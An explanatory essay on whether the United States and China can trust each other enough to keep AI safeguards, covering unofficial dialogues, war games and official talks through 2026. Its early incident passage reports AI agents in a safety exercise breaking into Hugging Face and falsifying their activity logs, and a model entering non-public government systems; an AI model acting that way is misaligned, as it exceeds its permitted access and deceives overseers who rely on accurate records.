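# Could the United States and China Trust Each Other Enough to Sustain AI Safeguards? Positions and Evidence from Unofficial Dialogues and War Games

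## US–China talks on AI, unofficial dialogues and simulations

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each treats the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Since 2023 their governments have also talked, with long gaps, about how to keep AI from causing a disaster. Scholars and former officials from the two countries discuss the same subject in private meetings, and research groups run simulations in which players act for governments in a fictional AI crisis. The central question in all these efforts is whether two rivals that expect little good faith from each other can agree on safeguards for AI and then keep them. A safeguard here means any agreed measure to lower the risks of AI, from an exchange of information to a binding limit.

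Kyle Chan, a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, gave the American broadcaster VOA an example of what such measures are for, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computer networks without a person directing each step, and loses control of it. The agent attacks a hospital in Shanghai. Officials in Beijing would see hostile traffic from American servers, falsified records and a hospital without working computers. They may have only minutes to decide whether to cut connections, strike back or wait, and even less time if the agent has damaged a military network. American officials may not yet know what happened. If they later call to say it was an accident, Chinese officials would have difficulty knowing whether to believe them, because a government that had ordered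 the attack would say the same.

Parts of this scenario have already happened. Reuters reported, according to VOA, that during a safety exercise nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs of their activity. OpenAI has said that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither incident caused physical harm. China would have more reason to suspect an American attack than Australia, which is a US ally.

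Experts on both sides worry about that misreading. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for a warning and no common idea of how to respond. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing has warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her remarks appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 survey of Chinese opinion by the newsletter aisafetychina.

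### Trust and what can stand in for it

Trust here means expecting a rival to keep its word even when one can neither check for a breach nor punish it. Washington and Beijing have very little of it. Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat who worked on China, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report from September 2026, that each side fears the other will exploit a chokepoint, hold back its rival's industry, or use AI against it.

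Two other things can partly substitute for trust. One is a shared interest in restraint, where each side holds back because a breach would hurt itself. Neither government wants a terrorist group to obtain a model that can hack into power stations. An American laboratory that secures such a model protects Americans whatever China does, so officials in Beijing can count on the precaution without trusting Washington. But interests shift, and a government that comes to believe a few months' lead will decide the contest may accept a danger it used to avoid.

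The other substitute for trust is verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites and watched the missiles being destroyed. Neither side had to believe in the other's good faith, but each had to be able to see what mattered and to see it early enough to respond. Both are harder with software than with missiles.

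Arguments about AI agreements often fail to distinguish trust, self-interest and verification. Low trust rules out only the measures that neither self-interest nor verification is strong enough to sustain. The main dispute is over how many measures remain possible.

### A ladder of safeguards

Possible safeguards can be ranked by how much trust or checking they need, and dialogue needs the least. Officials meet, describe the risks they see and explain how they handle them at home. If one side lies or stays silent, the other loses some time and perhaps reveals a little about its worries.

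The next measure is incident notice, a promise to warn the other government when an AI system does something dangerous across the border or might be about to. It is a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that makes a rival's conduct easier to read without limiting its power. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A government giving a warning has to admit a possibly embarrassing failure to a rival that may not believe the warning, as in the hospital case.

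A stated red line is a public commitment never to do something specific, such as letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A red line is easy to announce but much harder to rely on, because an outsider cannot easily look inside another country's command system. This is why red lines rank above incident notice, even though leaders may find them easier to announce.

With common safety tests, laboratories or public institutes in both countries test their frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) for the same dangerous abilities and compare results. This is sensitive because a rival can learn how to measure hacking skill from a good test of it, and can learn from the results what the other country's best model can do. Each side must also trust or verify that the model the other tested is the one in use.

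Verified limits are the most demanding safeguard. The two countries might cap the compute (computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres) that anyone may use to train a single model, and let inspectors or monitoring devices confirm that data centres stay under the cap. Such a deal would require less trust than a red line because each side could check the other's compliance. But it would be far more intrusive, and undetected cheating would do the most harm here, because the side that kept its word would have slowed down while the other went ahead.

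### Unofficial dialogues

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 consists of unofficial talks between experts, scholars and former officials of two countries, and its results are not binding. Track 1.5 adds serving officials who attend in a private capacity. The best-established Track 2 on AI brings together Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao works. It met 14 times between October 2019 and June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Tsinghua collection on AI in the two countries. Each side has also published three reports on AI terms. This work matters because two governments that mean different things by "incident" or "control" could discover the difference during a crisis.

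The restoration of military talks after 2022 shows how ideas from such meetings can become policy. China cut off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan that year. Beran was then the top China official on the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. She told NPR that the Americans used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks. They then negotiated over these ideas through formal channels, and in November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks. The US government already knew roughly what it wanted, and Track 2 let it learn what the Chinese side would accept without making an offer that Beijing could publicly refuse.

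Ideas can also start with the experts. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, credits "years of quiet dialogue" in Track 2 for the two presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. He took part in the meetings on military AI, so he knows them well but also has an interest in crediting them.

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, joined several unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She found people more candid in private because they did not have to reach a public consensus, and she heard a sense of shared vulnerability. Priorities differ at the official level, according to the same NPR report. American officials worry about cyber weaknesses and loss of control (operators being unable to stop or correct an AI system that acts against their intentions), while Chinese officials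 worry about regime stability and making their own hardware. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank that hosts such meetings, thinks they can gain time and lay groundwork but need some support from both governments to work. Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration engages with them less than previous administrations did.

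### How a war game runs

In a war game, also called a simulation or tabletop exercise, people play governments or other actors and make decisions in an invented scenario. The organisers write the scenario, often a few pages covering the date, the state of the technology and what has just gone wrong. They divide the players into teams, such as the American president's advisers, the Chinese leadership and an AI company, and may give each team information that the others lack. The teams confer for a fixed time and then hand in their moves, which can be public statements, secret orders, cyberattacks or offers to talk.

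A control team works out the consequences of the players' moves and introduces new events, called injects. In the hospital case, a second hospital might fail an hour after the Americans have promised that the danger is over, or a newspaper might print a memo in which the company's engineers had warned of the fault. After several rounds, which can represent hours or years, the players drop their roles and explain their choices in a debriefing. The debriefing is often more useful than the ending, because the ending depends heavily on which events the control team introduced.

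Who plays the Chinese side in a simulation matters a great deal. In a joint simulation, Americans play the US side and Chinese participants play the Chinese side, while in a role-played simulation people from one country play both. An all-American game can mostly reveal what Americans believe about Beijing, although it may still be a fair test of how Americans behave under pressure. Joint simulations avoid this problem, but their players are usually scholars or retired officials, who do not hold the power they pretend to hold and may choose their words with their own government in mind. Xiao has proposed joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI risks. In a parallel exercise, each country would presumably work through the same crisis at home and compare results with the other later.

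### The official talks, 2023 to 2026

Official talks on AI go back to the summit of 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, where Biden and Xi agreed to reopen military channels and have their governments discuss the risks of advanced AI. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed the technology's risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern, according to Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). Sun thinks the meeting made AI a standing item between the governments, which seems generous, since no second meeting followed for two years. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the delay to the make-up of the delegations.

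On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first red line on AI that the two countries had stated together, but it included no way to verify compliance. The newsletter aisafetychina attributes the statement to the Geneva meeting, whereas Shanahan credits unofficial (Track 2) dialogues. Both may have helped.

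Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that October. Trade dominated the outcome. The commitments in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) cover matters such as rare earths, chemicals used to make fentanyl, and Chinese retaliation against American chip makers. Formal talks on AI did not resume. Xiao (2026) wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* in September 2026 that the last official dialogue on the subject took place in May 2024.

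Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, but it gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks.

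In July, the two governments planned to meet in September, before Xi's visit to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for trade talks and also discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in a single sentence. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the American side proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The officials who handle tariffs therefore also handle AI safety. They have access to both leaders, but a trade dispute could disrupt their work on AI.

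After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints much of it. The Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two lists agree in substance on AI but differ in details.

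| | American text, as reprinted | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |
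| Military crisis communication | Not mentioned | Memorandum to follow "as soon as possible" |

Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, but since September 2026 the Trump administration has used it for AI in general. An "SI incident" therefore means an AI incident, and the channel would presumably cover today's systems, which makes the difference in names less alarming. It is still odd that the White House announced an agreement on vocabulary that the Chinese government did not follow in its own list. The mismatch suggests that the two governments may also need time to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

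Neither list defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi emphasized the misuse of AI by people. He said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue well and jointly prevent "misuse and abuse", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). His statement leaves open how much weight Beijing gives to accidental failures of AI systems.

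Trump quickly set limits on the arrangement. In May, China's ambassador had urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off". The day after the visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be putting on brakes and that he did not want to open up American technology to China while the United States led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. These statements are compatible with the two lowest rungs of the ladder but hard to reconcile with the highest.

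Bessent outlined part of the American agenda in a November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that runs Track 2 meetings. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and said the governments were still establishing the incident channel. Exchanging practices is a modest start, well short of running safety tests together. As of 17 November, EconoTimes noted, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, and the governments had announced no separate date for the November round.

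Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing had objected. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

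A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him referring both to "any military decisions" and to launching a "major military operation". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. He also did not explain whether a person must approve each action or only switch the system on.

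VOA found no mention of the understanding in any statement released after the talks, so no written text settles the matter. Trump and Xi did put another commitment in writing the same day, joining Russian President Vladimir Putin in a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as quoted in News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. For now, only one side has described the red line in the Shenzhen understanding, and from memory, so it is weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments published.

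It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. VOA had expected it around or during the Shenzhen summit, but the reports by Reuters, VOA and Bloomberg (the last published in Mint as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*) on what Bessent announced afterwards mention no separate session, definition of an incident or working channel. The two governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange they had promised.

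The US and Chinese armed forces, meanwhile, held their talks as scheduled. Their crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their maritime safety talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The officers in Shanghai reviewed how each side had applied existing rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, whereas the AI channel has no such rules yet.

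## The case that an agreement would be exploited

Sceptics in both countries think the other country's government would use an AI agreement to gain an advantage. American sceptics expect Beijing to talk for show and catch up while American companies hold back. Chinese sceptics expect Washington to propose limits that keep China in second place. Both groups find support in the first official talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and went badly.

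### The Geneva talks

Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Commerce Department officials also attended, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Americans brought technical experts and wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) by Scott Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and convenes Track 2 meetings on AI.

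Yang Tao, a diplomat who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led China's delegation. The official Chinese summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, also lists the ministries for science and industry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. These agencies played a supporting part, but their inclusion means American critics are not quite right when they say, as they often do, that China sent only diplomats. Beijing seems to have treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like its earlier climate talks with Washington, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

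The two sides had conflicting agendas before the meeting began. The United States had restricted sales of high-end AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Chinese delegation wanted those export controls lifted. According to the South China Morning Post (2024), an American official told reporters in advance that such policies were not negotiable and that the Americans would raise the security risks of China's use of AI.

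According to the official summary of the Geneva talks, each side described the risks it saw and what it was doing about them at home. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegates called for the United Nations to lead on global rules and objected sternly to American restrictions. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (The Economist, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the talks, the Chinese officials refused to discuss safety until the controls were gone. Such a refusal is hard to reconcile with the official summary, and the unofficial accounts seem to come largely from Americans.

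Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a "trap". He also thinks the subject seemed remote to them because China was focused on spreading AI through its economy and less on the most extreme systems. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official writing in Townhall (2026), blames a lack of American leverage and believes the United States now has it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* offers a more mundane explanation that deserves more attention, which is that an agreement between leaders creates little more than a channel for communication unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through.

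Beall's claim that Geneva produced nothing is too harsh if the meeting helped bring about the statement on nuclear weapons six months later, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". Washington was also partly responsible for the long gap after Geneva. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety at the time, according to Julian Gewirtz, who formerly worked on China at the National Security Council, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

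### What American sceptics expect

Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China's stated concern about AI safety is for show and meant "to make the Americans look bad". He also sees a commercial motive in the international plans China has proposed since 2023 for governing AI and sharing it with poorer countries. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that these plans win China prestige while making it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and costlier for American ones to compete.

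Hawks also worry that China would draw out negotiations. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* explains their view that China has an incentive to give up very little and that delay preserves the status quo, which often suits it. The article concedes that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. Some Americans suspect that Beijing exaggerates its weakness or its lack of ambition. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) and thinks it has simply fallen behind. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern, going back to China's entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and obtains easier terms.

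The evidence on laboratories is more concrete. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v4 model in April 2026, the accompanying documents left out safeguards that are common in American laboratories, according to The Economist. Most Chinese models are also open, meaning anyone can download and alter them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, said on ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories' testing for extreme risks was "nowhere near" the American level. His explanation, which does not involve bad faith, is that Chinese companies must already meet many government requirements and add little voluntary testing, whereas American companies faced few requirements and put their effort into voluntary tests.

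Chris McGuire makes the fullest American case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led AI policy toward China at the National Security Council under Biden and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. In May 2026 he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and believed it could catch up. He argues that as long as Beijing believes this, it will fear falling further behind more than it fears a terrorist with a dangerous model, and it will not accept limits that stop it from closing the gap. He adds that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that some blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. China has also had no equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis from which its leaders could learn caution.

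McGuire therefore wants to widen the gap. He calculates that Chinese companies will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. He thinks the American lead could grow to 18 or 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its export controls. In his view, Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply with an agreement because they feared being caught and punished.

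Yet McGuire supports a narrow dialogue about safety that leaves export controls out. According to VOA, he told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, but that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. MacCarthy and Schonander object that he treats the talks as though they were meant to end in an arms-control deal.

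Many of the people whom journalists call hawks expect little from talks but still want them. Sheehan has "very low expectations" for a grand bargain or a hotline and would put the effort into technical conversations about testing. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* sums up its advice in its subtitle, "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes crisis channels because they would not slow American companies, but warns that friendly talks can gradually lead to binding limits.

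Fewer people oppose talks outright. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, came close when he told Semafor that he did not see a path to cooperation for now, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. In the same article, Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's plan for talks, so the disagreement does not follow party lines.

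Miles Yu, who directs the China Center at the Hudson Institute, objects to quiet diplomacy itself. In *The Dangerous Delusion of Quiet Diplomacy with China*, he writes that American statesmen have heard for half a century that they should spare Beijing embarrassment, trust private assurances and keep talking behind closed doors. He thinks this approach has achieved very little. In *Diplomacy as Theater*, he also treats summits in Beijing as a long-standing Communist Party tactic. Yu is writing about American diplomacy toward China in general, but his argument would also apply to Track 2 meetings and to a confidential channel for reporting AI incidents. It is weakest against the incident channel, since a government that had to report every AI accident in public would probably report fewer of them.

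Ely Ratner, a former assistant secretary of defense, criticizes US policy toward China more broadly in *Trump's strategy of accommodation with China is a historic mistake* (Ratner, 2026). He sees the appeal of pausing the contest until the United States is stronger, but thinks the administration is wrong to bet that China will reciprocate American restraint.

### Chips and copied models

Each side mentions the dispute over export controls first. Many Chinese officials and scholars think the controls reveal what Washington really wants. Chinese delegates raised American "restrictions and suppression" in Geneva. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, a report in Chinese state media, cited observers who blamed an American "obsession" with competition for obstructing cooperation. Later that month, the Institute for China-America Studies in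 Washington (ICAS, 2024) called AI the new front line of American technology denial.

One apparent solution would be for the United States to ease its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safeguards. Singer, who favours talks, says Washington should reject this trade in 2026 as it did in 2024. Third Way's *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing?* also opposes giving China advanced chips in exchange for short-term deals. Washington could not easily take the chips back if Beijing stopped honouring its safety commitments, which it could do at any time. McGuire points out that the United States would then be relying on China's goodwill while facing a stronger China.

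Beijing's interest in this trade is less clear than it was in 2024. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides did not discuss chip controls at the Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026). By then China had begun restricting imports of American chips itself, because it wants its companies to use domestic ones. Gewirtz has also noticed a tension between Chinese laboratories that want Nvidia's chips and regulators who stop them from buying. This evidence weakens the American claim that Beijing seeks AI talks mainly to get chips. But the controls irritate Beijing as much as before, as its objection to the new limits on remote access in November showed.

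Americans have their own grievance, distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. The copy can match much of the original's performance at a fraction of the cost. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models and of deliberately stripping out their security protections. The office did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice, according to the Los Angeles Times. McGuire, however, attributes it to Beijing and groups it with chip smuggling as part of a campaign to steal American technology. The distinction matters because Beijing might agree to restrain companies it has merely failed to stop, but would have little reason to end copying that it directs.

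Distillation also makes joint safety tests harder to arrange, because testers and people trying to copy a model both ask it many questions and record its answers. The two countries could exchange test methods without giving each other access to models, but even that requires care. Singer suggests that they discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts that extract sensitive data.

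### What Chinese sceptics expect

Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at Carnegie, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a technologically superior power. Part of the reason is historical. In the 19th century, foreign powers used military victories to force China to open ports, give up territory and accept low tariffs. Chinese people call these agreements the "unequal treaties", and schools still teach them as the start of a century of humiliation. Zhao says this history makes officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status.

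Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in Track 2 meetings, describes the objections more fully. Some Chinese observers believe that Washington proposes guardrails that constrain others when the American lead is small, and relies on pressure when the lead is overwhelming. In their view, American interest in talks in 2026 is a sign that China is catching up, and a reason for China to be careful about what it signs. Others ask why a country without a basic federal law on AI presents itself as the leader on safety, and say that if Americans are so worried, they should slow down their own companies first.

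Some Chinese experts worry that joint tests could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies and sensitive government data. Outsiders may need a frontier model's training data, code and weights (the learned numbers that make it work) to check it thoroughly. The Chinese experts would probably treat such deep inspection as a red line, even though promises are difficult to verify without it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told The Economist that data used to monitor safety is hard to separate from data that helps to develop AI. So this fear has a technical basis, and an American company would have the same reason to keep Chinese inspectors out.

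Chinese analysts also doubt that American promises will last. Congress or the next president could undo an agreement, and some analysts fear that a later administration would use China's concessions as evidence that China had not complied. The Geneva dialogue, which one administration started and the next let lapse, supports the worry that an agreement would not last.

Not all Chinese authors who write about distrust are sceptics. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), the English edition of the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian criticises Washington for framing export controls and technology alliances as matters of national security, but argues for more cooperation. Qi Haotian writes in the same volume that both countries hope to change the status quo in military AI in their own favour, and could "win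 the race but lose security". Including China in that judgement is unusually frank for a Chinese scholar. Another scholar, Huang Ping, draws the opposite lesson from the unequal treaties. According to Sinification's *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026), he thinks the new dialogue gives China a brief chance to secure a place in AI governance, and that China risks being shut out for a long time if it misses that chance.

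### A disputed Chinese text

On 13 May 2026, the day Trump landed in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) published *The Great Changes in the World*, a report on relations with the United States. Foreign analysts read CICIR closely because it is a research arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The report says the two countries have entered a new phase of "strategic stalemate" and urgently need to find a way to get along. It proposes a relationship of "constructive strategic stability".

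Zenel Garcia, in War on the Rocks, thinks the word "stalemate" reveals Beijing's intentions. Mao Zedong used it in his 1938 lectures on protracted war for the second of three phases, in which the weaker side builds its strength before going on the offensive. Garcia also points to a phrase about "seeking cooperation through struggle", which he thinks the English version of the report softens. If he is right, Beijing would see an AI agreement as a pause in which to catch up.

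Other readers disagree. In *How China and US can coexist peacefully while locked in strategic stalemate*, Shi presents the same report as a road map to peaceful coexistence. Wang and Jiang (2026), two scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, use the term in a way that does not fit Mao's sequence. In *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹*, they write that a long stalemate could lead to steadier relations or to confrontation, and that much depends on the choices of both countries.

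Garcia acknowledges that the report leaves the third phase unnamed and that official statements have not repeated the term. He does not count this against his reading, because diplomats and intelligence analysts write for different audiences. That may explain the omission, but it also makes his reading hard to disprove. It is safer to conclude only that influential people in Beijing believe standing firm brought the Americans to the table. Tracking People's Daily's *Gao Fei on Building a China-US Relationship of Constructive Strategic Stability* reports that Gao, who heads the China Foreign Affairs University, made that argument openly in the Party's main newspaper. Holding this belief does not mean they would break an agreement later.

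### Testing the argument

American and Chinese sceptics rely on much the same four premises:

1. The other government comes to the talks for advantage, and its concern about safety is largely a pretence.
2. It would break an agreement when that paid, and the breach would be hard to detect or punish.
3. The side that kept its word would lose ground in the race.
4. Going without an agreement is safer than having a flawed one.

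The claim that China feigns concern about AI safety to embarrass the United States was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because China has since done more than that aim would require. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. The 2024 version of China's official AI safety framework hardly mentioned misuse or loss of control, but the 2025 version gave both more space. Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Lab, also leads a new working group on technical standards for AI safety.

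Private conversations have changed too, though not among everyone. Sheehan asked people involved in the 2025 framework what its new passages meant, and they told him that safety was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. People putting on a performance would probably have prepared a better answer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company restricted access to it. Sheehan then heard conflicting reports about the Chinese bureaucracy: some officials played the model down, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk. Samm Sacks likewise had the impression that summer of a shared sense of vulnerability. But the Track 2 participant who writes Geopolitechs found in May that Chinese policymakers and companies still cared mostly about chip restrictions, content rules and copyright.

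Mythos changed minds in Washington as well, so doubts about sincerity apply to both governments. Sincerity also matters less than the sceptics suppose, because a government that wants prestige from an incident channel has a reason to respond when the other government uses it.

The second premise has more historical support. R Street cites the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building a huge weapons programme. It also cites the 1922 naval treaty, which limited battleships until Japan left the system in the 1930s and built as it liked. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) favours diplomacy but concedes that China has a poor record on earlier promises, including the 2015 cybersecurity agreement. These cases are good evidence against limits that nobody can check. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors. Japan, by contrast,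 gave two years' notice before its naval commitments ended, so its rivals had warning, although they were slow to rebuild. McGuire goes further and says that any AI agreement would be impossible to verify, a technical claim that these precedents cannot settle.

On the third premise, the American and Chinese arguments partly contradict each other. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. If both countries agree to stop at the level American companies have already reached, China can keep working for eight months and catch up, and the United States will have wasted its lead. If both agree to stop where they are, the gap remains and China has accepted second place. Each fear is reasonable for one kind of limit, but the same limit cannot both erase the American lead and make it permanent. Negotiators would have to find terms between the two, and secret cheating could still hurt whichever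 side was honest.

The concern that an agreement would waste the American lead has little force against the most modest measures, such as incident warnings, which do not slow anyone's research. Even an agreement to restrain development would not necessarily give up that lead. Geopolitechs notes that if Washington starts reviewing powerful models before release, American companies will slow down regardless of what China does. An agreement that got Beijing to review its models too would then protect the American position.

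That leaves the choice between a flawed agreement and none. McGuire's alternative works only if a wider American lead makes China more willing to negotiate. Zhao's account suggests it would make China less willing, because Chinese strategists distrust agreements most when the other side is stronger. Experience so far does not settle which is right. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation demanded relief from export controls. Beijing later accepted the nuclear statement, the new dialogue and the incident channel while the main controls remained in place. Pressure may have worked, or these steps may have required too little of China to be worth refusing. Beall credits American leverage for the return to talks and Gao credits Chinese resistance, but neither has shown that the talks would have failed without it.

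A bigger lead would also only delay the danger. McGuire himself estimates that maximum pressure would put China at most two years behind. Its laboratories would then have models as dangerous as today's American ones, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The United States could use those two years to repair its software and strengthen its defences, which is a serious argument for a bigger lead. But a terrorist could still misuse a Chinese model when it arrived, and McGuire accepts that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation.

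## The case for modest safeguards based on shared interest

Some precautions are worth taking even if a government expects its rival to cheat. If the United States keeps its own AI from launching a missile by mistake, Americans are safer whether or not China does the same. Advocates of modest safeguards accept much of what sceptics say about bad faith, but argue that it doesn't matter for measures like this one, which each side would want anyway.

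R. David Edelman, a former White House official, has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue for seven years, with Xiao Qian as his Chinese counterpart. In Hass and Edelman's *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, he says the dialogue happens in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Both governments fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for hacking or biological weapons, and both fear an accidental war. Edelman was struck that people in Beijing now say, as Americans have for years, that AI is moving faster than their government can follow.

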